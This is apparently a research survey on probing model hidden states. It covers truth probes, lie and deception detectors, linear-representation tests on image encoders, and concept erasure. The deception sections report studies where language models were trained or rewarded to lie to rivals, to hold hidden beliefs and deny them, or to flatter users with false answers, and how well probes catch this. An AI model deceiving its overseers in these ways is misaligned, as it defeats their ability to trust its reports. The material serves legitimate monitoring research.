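In an early test, truth probes worked on a new topic but failed on negation, a simple new combination. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on a LLaMA model's hidden states for true and false statements on six topics. These probes were 81% to 83% accurate on a seventh topic, scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

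Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in 2024 with *Truth is Universal*, which found two relevant directions. True and false statements swap sides along one direction when they contain a negation, but stay on the same sides along the other. The paper's classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more realistic lies.

More recent work shows that the outcome depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false ones above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

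A probe that detects only whether the city and country belong together would produce this inversion. Truth is the exclusive-or of two properties, "the city and country don't match" and "the statement is not negated", so the model has to compute it in later layers before a linear probe can read it. Poulis and colleagues' measurements fit this account. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and co-authors had studied, the two directions each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more than the other.

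Comparisons of numbers show a similar inversion. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's truth probes with classifiers that see only the words of a statement. A word-based classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe classified 7% of the "smaller than" statements correctly in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Both scores are higher than the word-based classifier's, but the first is still almost completely inverted and the second is close to chance.

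### Other topics, tasks and prompts

Probes transfer unevenly between tasks, even in the later layers. The table gives results from layer 25 of the Llama model that Poulis and colleagues studied.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | Facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |
| Counting how many of two cities are in a country | The same for five cities | 0.57 |
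| Counting how many of five cities are in a country | The same task | 0.82 |

The last two rows show that the answer for five cities was partly readable, but not along the direction that worked for two. With only two cities, the model can check each one separately and doesn't need to count.

The prompt also affects which direction works best for a probe. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement about a city, the best probe direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the plain statement. Yet adding the question also improved some transfer, with probes trained on one-step arithmetic reaching an AUC of 1.0 on facts. Bhandari and colleagues cite other work in which truth probes were sensitive to paraphrases and typos.

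These failures could mean that models have many separate notions of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of probes from different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that only well-aligned probes transferred. But 0.5 is a high cutoff for "near-orthogonal", since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

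Cosine similarity can also be misleading here because it counts coordinates that hardly vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 0.01, their scores correlate at 0.995, so in practice they are almost the same probe.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore compare probes w_A and w_B with

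w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The result is less surprising than it looks. If a probe trained on the test topic is almost perfect, any other probe whose scores correlate with it must do well too. The measure also requires a probe for the new topic, so it can't warn anyone before they have labels.

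In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but failed on lies told to please a user, with an AUC of only about 0.55. Ying and colleagues collected these lies by asking the model science questions twice. The second time, the user claimed to be an expert and stated an answer, and the researchers counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

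A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including this one. So a shared direction exists, although training on one kind of truth doesn't find it. But the combined probe was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind. Training the model further as a chat assistant seems to have widened the gap. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected lies told to please a user with an AUC of 0.74 in the original model and 0.62 in the chat version.

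### Deception probes

Some deception probes transfer very well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites results by Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors, who trained probes on honest and deceptive instructions and reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on other deception scenarios. The paper also cites results from models that had gone through reinforcement learning, where the average AUC of probes fell to 0.376 in new domains. An AUC below 0.5 can look like evidence that the model has learned to hide the truth.

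Jayabahu shows that the choice of training data alone can produce such a score. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the correct move are the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be reading either one. On rival trials they are opposites, so a probe that reads the correct move will rank the true bits in exactly the wrong order. The table gives AUCs for the true bit on rival trials, at the final layer.

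| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gives all rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The true bit was perfectly readable in all three models, including the two where the first probe suggested the reverse. But the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The game is an easy case because the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it.

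Retraining a probe for each new setting can also make generalization look worse than it is. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 versions of the instruction to deceive. Probes retrained on each version's ally trials had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe trained on a reference version stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the version with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials.

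*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers the broadest comparison across models. It tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 language models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers then tested the detectors on 13 models they had trained to hold a hidden belief and lie about it. Both probes did much worse on these models, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the models' answers.

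Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers had used the written reasoning to verify what the models believed. *Did you lie?* presents evidence that many models trained for such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. This makes earlier results harder to interpret, because a probe that finds no lie in such a model could be right.

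## Does a successful probe show that the encoder represents the concept linearly?

A successful probe shows that a concept can be decoded linearly, but not that the encoder represents it linearly or that the network uses it. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that even a random encoder will pass a linear-probe test if it is wide enough, and they propose three further tests. Trained image encoders usually beat untrained ones on these tests but fall far short of the maximum score. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change or remove the concept and see how the output changes.

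### Why random features can pass a probe test

A random feature map turns an input into a list of numbers by applying untrained, random functions, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum of the pixels. With enough of these functions, a weighted sum of their outputs can approximate almost any smooth property of the input.

To state this precisely, write ψ_ω for the function with random parameters ω, and draw d of them to form the hidden state

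h(x) = (ψ_ω₁(x), …, ψ_ω_d(x)) / √d.

Suppose no function ever exceeds K in absolute value, and each of k concepts is a weighted average over all possible random functions,

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)],

where the mean square of the weights β(ω) is at most R². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, some linear probe reads all k concepts with a total mean squared error of at most ε, provided that

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ).

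The proof uses a probe that gives coordinate i the weight β(ωᵢ)/√d, so its output is the average of β(ωᵢ)ψ_ωᵢ(x) over d random draws. This average has the right expected value, and its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. Adding up the errors for k concepts and applying Markov's inequality gives the bound. For one concept with K = 1 and R = 3, 1,800 coordinates are enough to keep the squared error within 0.05 with 90% probability.

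R is large for concepts that the random functions express poorly, so the proposition doesn't show whether 768 random coordinates are enough for "dog". It shows that good weights exist, but not that a researcher could find them with a limited number of labels. Still, the warning applies to more than probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study in which standard methods falsely detected social emotions in a dead fish, notes that several interpretation methods produce plausible results on random networks.

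### Three further tests

Kutluozen and colleagues say that an encoder is a "linear world model" of a set of concepts z if

h = Wz + μ + e,

where μ is a constant and the remainder e is uncorrelated with the concepts and has little variance compared with Wz. This is stricter than linear accessibility, because the chosen concepts must account for most of the hidden state's variance.

Reverse predictivity measures that share by running the regression backwards. Instead of predicting the concepts from the hidden state, it predicts the hidden state from the concepts. If ĥ is the best linear prediction and h̄ is the average hidden state, then

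reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

For example, suppose a hidden state has 14 uncorrelated coordinates. The first two are the concepts z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1, and the other 12 have variance 4 each. Then:

- Probe R² = 1, because h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = z₂.
- Reverse R² = 2 / (2 + 12 × 4) = 0.04.

Two concepts can fill at most two dimensions, so reverse R² has a ceiling. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances of the principal components, and r of the concepts are linearly independent, the ceiling is

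C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

In the example it is 8/50 = 0.16, so the concepts take up a quarter of the variance that any two could.

Spectral concentration uses only the r components with the most variance, rescales each to variance 1, and averages the share of each component's variance that the concepts explain linearly. In the example it is zero, because the two largest components come from the other 12 coordinates. The third test, style transfer, trains a probe on pictures in one style and tests it on pictures with the same underlying concepts in another style.

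A low reverse R² doesn't rule out a linear representation in the sense used so far. If the other 12 coordinates in the example are lighting, camera angle and ten more concepts, the encoder represents all 14 linearly, yet the reverse R² for the first two is still 0.04. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that the remainder may contain other factors, but they treat the tests as necessary, though not sufficient, conditions for a linear world model of the chosen concepts, so they take a low score to rule one out.

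### Equal probes, different hidden states

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests in a simulation with two concepts, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. They passed the concepts through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small network. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to predict the concepts through a linear output layer, in some cases with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The table gives approximate results for networks with 1,024 outputs. For the last column, the researchers trained the probe on points where both concepts were near 0 and tested it on points further out.

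| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Probe R² further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The ordinary probe can't distinguish these networks. Weight decay probably raises reverse R² by pushing the concepts into high-variance directions, because reading a concept from a low-variance direction takes large output weights, which weight decay penalizes. Without weight decay, reverse R² was still within about 2% of its ceiling of 0.80. The concepts occupied that network's two highest-variance directions, but about a fifth of the variance lay in other directions.

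Two of the tests become less informative as networks get wider. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.31 with 64 outputs to 0.71 with 1,024, and its probe also transferred better. Only reverse R² kept a large gap between trained and untrained networks at every width.

### DINOv3

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues rendered 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one with sea animals and the other with horses. Each scene had four people and two animals, and they probed for 12 position values, two per figure. The table compares a trained DINOv3 encoder with an untrained copy, using the 768-coordinate class token.

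| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Probe R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

More than half of the original gap in probe R² came from the penalty on the probe's weights. The untrained encoder's hidden states had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained encoder's, so the same penalty shrank its probe's weights much more. Tuning the penalty hardly affected reverse R², which was about nine times as high for the trained encoder as for the untrained one. By this measure, training not only made the positions readable but also increased their share of the hidden states' variance, though they still accounted for less than a third of the variance they could have.

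To test transfer between styles, the researchers used the average of the patch vectors. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. In the untrained encoder, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence of learned structure, because the gap between the two encoders didn't shrink when the style changed. But the probe transferred only moderately well. With a tuned penalty, the correlation across styles was 0.57 for averaged patches and 0.46 for the class token. Even after the researchers rescaled the class-token predictions to suit the new style, R² was only 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

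Raw pixels give a reverse R² almost as high as DINOv3's 0.18. Kutluozen and colleagues shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, ran the same regressions without an encoder, and got a probe R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, which is 42% of its ceiling. Each figure moves only within its own lane, which probably makes its position easy to read from pixels. DINOv3's score therefore shows that its hidden states vary with position much more than a random network's do, but it doesn't show that training organized them around position more than the pictures already were. The paper gives no style-transfer score for pixels, which would have been a useful comparison.

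### Other encoders and other pictures

All six vision transformers in the study had a higher reverse R² than their untrained copies on these scenes, by 0.145 to 0.235. They included CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, and DeiT, which learns from labels. Among the DINOv3 encoders, the largest had a higher probe R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). The reverse R² may be lower because a larger encoder represents more things besides the 12 positions.

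Transfer across styles was less consistent. Trained CLIP had a correlation of 0.34, barely above the 0.31 of its untrained copy. A ResNet-50, which isn't a transformer, did worse after training (0.27) than before (0.46).

On some other image datasets, the comparison of reverse R² has the opposite result. The table gives results for the trained DINOv3 first, then the untrained one. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes/no labels, and the other three are standard image datasets with known factors such as size and position.

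| Pictures | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.39, 0.07 | 0.17, 0.07 | 0.28, 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.61 | 0.11, 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.11, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85, 0.61 | 0.19, 0.40 | 0.53, 0.42 |

On dSprites, the trained encoder is much easier to probe, but the untrained one has a reverse R² almost seven times as high. This is probably because these pictures show a single object on a plain background, so a few factors control most of the pixels. On 3D Shapes, raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. An untrained encoder can therefore get a high reverse R² if its output stays close to its input.

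The result also depends on how researchers write the factors as numbers. In the table, cyclic factors such as hue are written as a sine and a cosine, and categories such as shape are left out. When Kutluozen and colleagues instead put every factor, including the categories, on a plain scale from 0 to 1, DINOv3's deficit of 0.56 on 3D Shapes became a lead of 0.08. This reversed the sign of the difference for two of the six combinations of transformer and picture set. Reverse R² is therefore a poor score for ranking encoders, although it can still show that a probe reads only a small part of the hidden state.

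### Variance is not use

Reverse R² and spectral concentration will be low for some concepts that an encoder represents well. If superposition packs 1,000 independent, equally strong concepts into a hidden state, each explains only 0.1% of the variance. Curved codes can also score low. If an encoder places the days of the week on a circle, reverse R² is 0.33 when the concept is the day's number from 0 to 6, but 1 when the concepts are the sine and cosine of the day's angle.

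A concept that explains little of the variance can also matter as much to the network's task as one that explains a lot. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two properties of 32 yes/no inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were "yes". The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, by the same measure as reverse R². Starting training on the hard property earlier narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

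The researchers then added or subtracted the difference of means for one property at a time. This reversed the network's answers about that property without changing its answers about the other. The hard property needed a much smaller shift because its two values lay closer together. A network can therefore use a property that accounts for little of the variance. A large share of variance also doesn't show that a property took much computation, since a linear probe could read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

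Architecture also affects which property takes up the most variance in a network's hidden states. Lampinen and colleagues trained two types of image network to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects: ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, and networks without them. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest in both types. Near the output, however, colour took up the most variance in the networks without shortcuts, while shape did in the ResNets. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that a property the network relies on may be hard to find in its hidden states unless researchers already know what to look for.

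A probe may also find a direction that the network doesn't use. Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, using prompts that ended in "was born in 19". They took the hidden states for two people, replaced the first one's component along the probe direction with the second one's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the second person's. With an unregularized probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a ridge probe whose penalty they had chosen for this purpose, it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained directly on such swaps. The hidden states had a variance of only 3.83 along the ridge direction, compared with 25,570 along their largest principal component, so the effective direction was far from the one with the most variance.

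In Llama, the unregularized probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people, so testing on held-out data would have revealed the problem. In the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also tested, the unregularized probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out data, but changing the hidden state along the unregularized probe's direction had almost no effect on the output. A researcher choosing the penalty by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong probe for an intervention.

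### Removing a concept

Another way to test for use is to erase the concept and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states onto the subspace that this classifier ignores.
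3. Repeat with new classifiers until none does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in percent for BERT's final hidden states, with all the words of the sentence visible to the model.

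| Concept | Probe | Words, intact | Words, concept removed | Words, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Across the six concepts in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal. Six concepts are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but phrase boundaries alone show that a readable concept can be unimportant to a particular output. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries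 in earlier layers. The effect of removal also depends on the task. When BERT had to fill in masked words instead, removing the boundary information lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

The large drops are harder to interpret. To erase grammatical relations, the method removed 738 directions from hidden states with only 768 coordinates, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for three concepts. For two of them, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the results give no evidence that BERT used those two concepts.

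They then tried a gentler method called mean projection, which removes one direction per class: the difference between that class's mean and the mean of the rest. Erasing grammatical relations this way removed 41 directions and lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but the effect is about 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

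*LEACE* (2023) explains why removing so few directions is enough to defeat a linear probe. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. Its method makes the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that equalizes these averages. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT this way reduced the rank of the hidden states by 17, compared with 360 for the older method. The edit damaged word prediction most in layer 11 of 12, although probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers.

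The same method works on larger models. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on parts of speech, or on something closely correlated with them.

If removing a concept has no effect, that is weaker evidence, because the network may have used the concept before the point of removal. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could partly decode how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the directions the probes found from the hidden states had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by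 97 percentage points. However, further interventions suggested that the attention step uses the nesting information to find the partner.

A probe's accuracy on a hidden state doesn't show whether the model uses that state. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count the black shapes in a picture. They copied the vector for one shape's patch from a picture with two shapes into the same position in a picture with only one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, although probes read the count poorly from such patches. In the final layers, probes on the patches were over 90% accurate, but copying the vectors changed nothing. The model takes its answer from the class token, so by then the count in the patches could no longer affect the answer.

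## How can one find out why a probe failed?

A low probe score can have several causes, and a researcher can separate them by changing one part of the test at a time. The order of these changes matters because an undetected fault can make a later test misleading. For example, a neural-network probe with too few labels will overfit, and its low score could then seem to rule out a nonlinear code.

| Step | Test | Result to look for | Likely cause |
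|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train on more labels and try other penalties | The score keeps rising, or depends heavily on the penalty | Too few labels or a bad penalty |
| 2 | Probe every layer and several positions | A clear peak somewhere else | Wrong layer or position |
| 3 | Fit an attentive probe to the separate patches or tokens | A far better score than any probe on their average | Pooling lost the information |
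| 4 | Redefine the labels, or fit separate probes to subgroups | The new probes succeed | Badly chosen labels |
| 5 | Fit a quadratic or small neural probe to the same vectors | A large gain on the trained encoder but not on an untrained one | A nonlinear code |
| 6 | Group test examples by the number of other active concepts | Few errors when little else is active, and steadily more after that | Crowding by other concepts |
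| 7 | Compare every probe with its own baseline | No probe clearly beats it | The concept is absent or very weak |

Two causes can occur together, so a positive result is no reason to skip the remaining steps.

### Labels, layers and patches

A learning curve plots the test score against the number of training labels. The researcher might train on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, retuning the penalty each time and keeping the same test set. If each doubling still raises the score, more labels should help. If the curve is flat and the training score is low and close to the test score, more labels won't help much, and either the penalty is too strong or no weighted sum fits the concept well.

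For a rare concept, the curve should be plotted against the number of positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negative ones instead of a balanced set raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. A very low score from ten positives may therefore improve if more negatives are added. For their main results, the researchers fixed the penalty in advance because a validation set would have used up scarce positives. A low score obtained this way could still be due to a poorly chosen penalty.

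The sweep over layers is more informative with both a linear and a nonlinear probe. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) probed a transformer trained on planetary orbits for the force acting on the planet. In the early blocks, a small neural network predicted the force better than a linear probe did. The linear probe improved with depth and reached a correlation of about 0.91 at block 9. If a concept seems to be encoded nonlinearly at one layer, the network may therefore not have finished computing it.

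The third step requires both the attentive probe and a small neural network trained on the averaged vector. If only the attentive probe does well, as happened with the bird calls, averaging probably caused the linear probe's failure. If both do well, the averaged vector still contains the concept in a nonlinear form.

### Unsuitable labels, nonlinear codes and crowding

A probe's errors often suggest better labels. In Othello, a colour probe's errors depend on whose turn it is, which suggests fitting one probe for each player's turns or switching to ownership labels. The effect was milder in the orbit study, where separate weights for each time step raised the correlation from 0.91 to 0.96. Splitting the data gives the probe more parameters, so the baselines need the same split.

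Even a probe that detects a concept perfectly will get a mediocre score if many of the test labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that their probes had correctly marked as ungrammatical many sentences that a standard dataset labeled grammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the majority judgment disagreed with 25% of the original labels.

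A quadratic probe is a good next step because it is still easy to fit. It is a linear probe that also takes the square of every coordinate and the product of every pair as inputs. This adds 18,528 inputs for LeWM's 192 coordinates, but more than eight million for 4,096 coordinates, where a small neural network is usually more practical. Either probe should also be run on an untrained encoder for comparison. In Othello, this comparison showed that the nonlinear colour probe relied mostly on something the model had learned.

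If crowding causes the failure, the probe's squared error should rise roughly linearly with the number of other active concepts, because the variance of random interference is proportional to that number. With random directions in 192 dimensions and concepts of strength 1, twenty more active concepts would add about 0.1 to the squared error. An exclusive-or code causes errors even in the simplest pictures. Nobody has a full list of active concepts, but the number of labelled objects in a picture can serve as a rough count. Busy pictures also tend to contain smaller, half-hidden dogs, so a fair test pastes the same dog at the same size into plain and busy scenes. If crowding is the cause, sparse coding is worth trying, although in simulations it helped only when the researchers could learn a good dictionary.

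The hardest cause to establish is that the encoder doesn't represent the concept, because there is always another probe to try. Yang and colleagues' study of viewpoint rotation comes fairly close to showing weak encoding. Linear probes decoded the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, so the probing procedure worked. The same procedure decoded the viewer's resulting orientation poorly in every layer, and neural-network probes led to the same conclusions. The models also did badly on the task itself, and one of the two probed in detail, a vision-language model, answered only 49% of the questions correctly. If a model's behaviour does depend on the concept, the model must encode it somewhere, so it makes sense to keep looking.

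### Is the most accurate probe the best one?

The fifth step raises an old dispute. Pimentel, Valvoda and co-authors argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the label Y in bits, and H(Y|h) the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state h is known. A probe q that assigns probabilities to labels has an average loss H_q(Y|h), which can't be lower than H(Y|h). Therefore

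I(Y;h) = H(Y) − H(Y|h) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|h).

A better probe has a lower loss and brings the bound closer to the true value. On this view, if a probe learns the task, the encoder contains the structure, since the probe can only learn the task from information in the hidden state.

Hewitt and Liang argue that if an encoder loses nothing about its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In one experiment, they trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent in a sentence. A neural network got 92.3% right and a simpler bilinear probe got 89.0%. On a control task with random rules, the neural network got 93.0% and the bilinear probe got 82.4%. The neural network's 3.3-point lead on the real task could therefore come from its greater ability to learn.

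Pimentel and colleagues accept the premise and conclude that if BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector, its hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same would be true of an untrained encoder that never gives two inputs the same vector. Total information is then useless for comparing encoders.

Their experiments also show that even a strong probe's results depend on more than the information in the vectors. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. For English, 0.23 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT, and 0.39 with fastText. For Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, which would mean that BERT's vectors contain less information about part of speech. That is impossible under the paper's assumptions, because BERT's vectors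 determine the word. They attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. Choose a set V of permitted probes, each of which can also ignore its input. Let H_V(Y|h) be the lowest average loss, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, that any probe in V can reach. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss without looking at h. The usable information is

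I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a suitable fixed variance, and the losses use natural logarithms, usable information equals R² times the variance of the concept. An R² score is therefore a measure of usable information.

In the exclusive-or example with four equally common points, the hidden state contains 1 bit of information about the label. The best linear probe gives both labels a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. Once the next layer adds the right nonlinear unit, a linear probe can get arbitrarily close to 1 bit. Computation can therefore increase usable information, even though it cannot increase mutual information with the label. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds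 no information in Shannon's sense but makes the message much easier to use.

This removes much of the dispute, because the two sides choose different sets V. Allowing powerful probes tests whether the hidden state contains any information about dogs, while allowing only linear ones tests whether a single unit in the next layer could respond to dogs. The difference between the two results, in bits, measures how much of the information a linear probe misses. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also notes that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information.

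The definition refers to the best probe in V, however, and says nothing about how many labels it takes to find it.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov include that cost in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online code, she sends the first t₁ labels without any probe, which takes log₂K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses its probabilities to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

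L_online = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A concept that takes few examples to learn gives a short code, because the probe compresses well from an early stage.

The variational code instead charges for the probe directly. Let α be a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and β the distribution after training. Then

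L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_w(yᵢ | hᵢ)].

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The second is the number needed to describe the labels given the probe, averaged over weights w drawn from β.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's real and random part-of-speech tags. The table gives results for a neural-network probe on ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same vector in every context.

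| Measure | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Variational code, kilobits | 163 | 267 |
| Online code, kilobits | 173 | 302 |

A probe on this layer predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, because a word's random tag never depends on the sentence, while its real tag can. But the probe has to memorize the random tags word by word, which makes their code much longer. When training could prune unneeded units, the probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

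Code length also distinguishes trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy does. In a second part-of-speech experiment, accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer was 97.8%, against 95.7% when the layers above the word vectors had random weights. The online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively. When a linear probe fails, a neural probe with a shorter total code is better evidence that the concept is encoded nonlinearly than one that is merely more accurate, because the code length also reflects the probe's complexity.

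### Do sparse autoencoder features make better probes?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might also improve a weak probe. If its units match real concepts, a probe that reads only a few of them should need fewer labels and be more robust. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 datasets with the language model Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main tests on a Llama model. They chose the 16 or 128 SAE units whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty on them. They compared these probes with logistic regression, principal component regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a neural network, all applied to the original hidden states.

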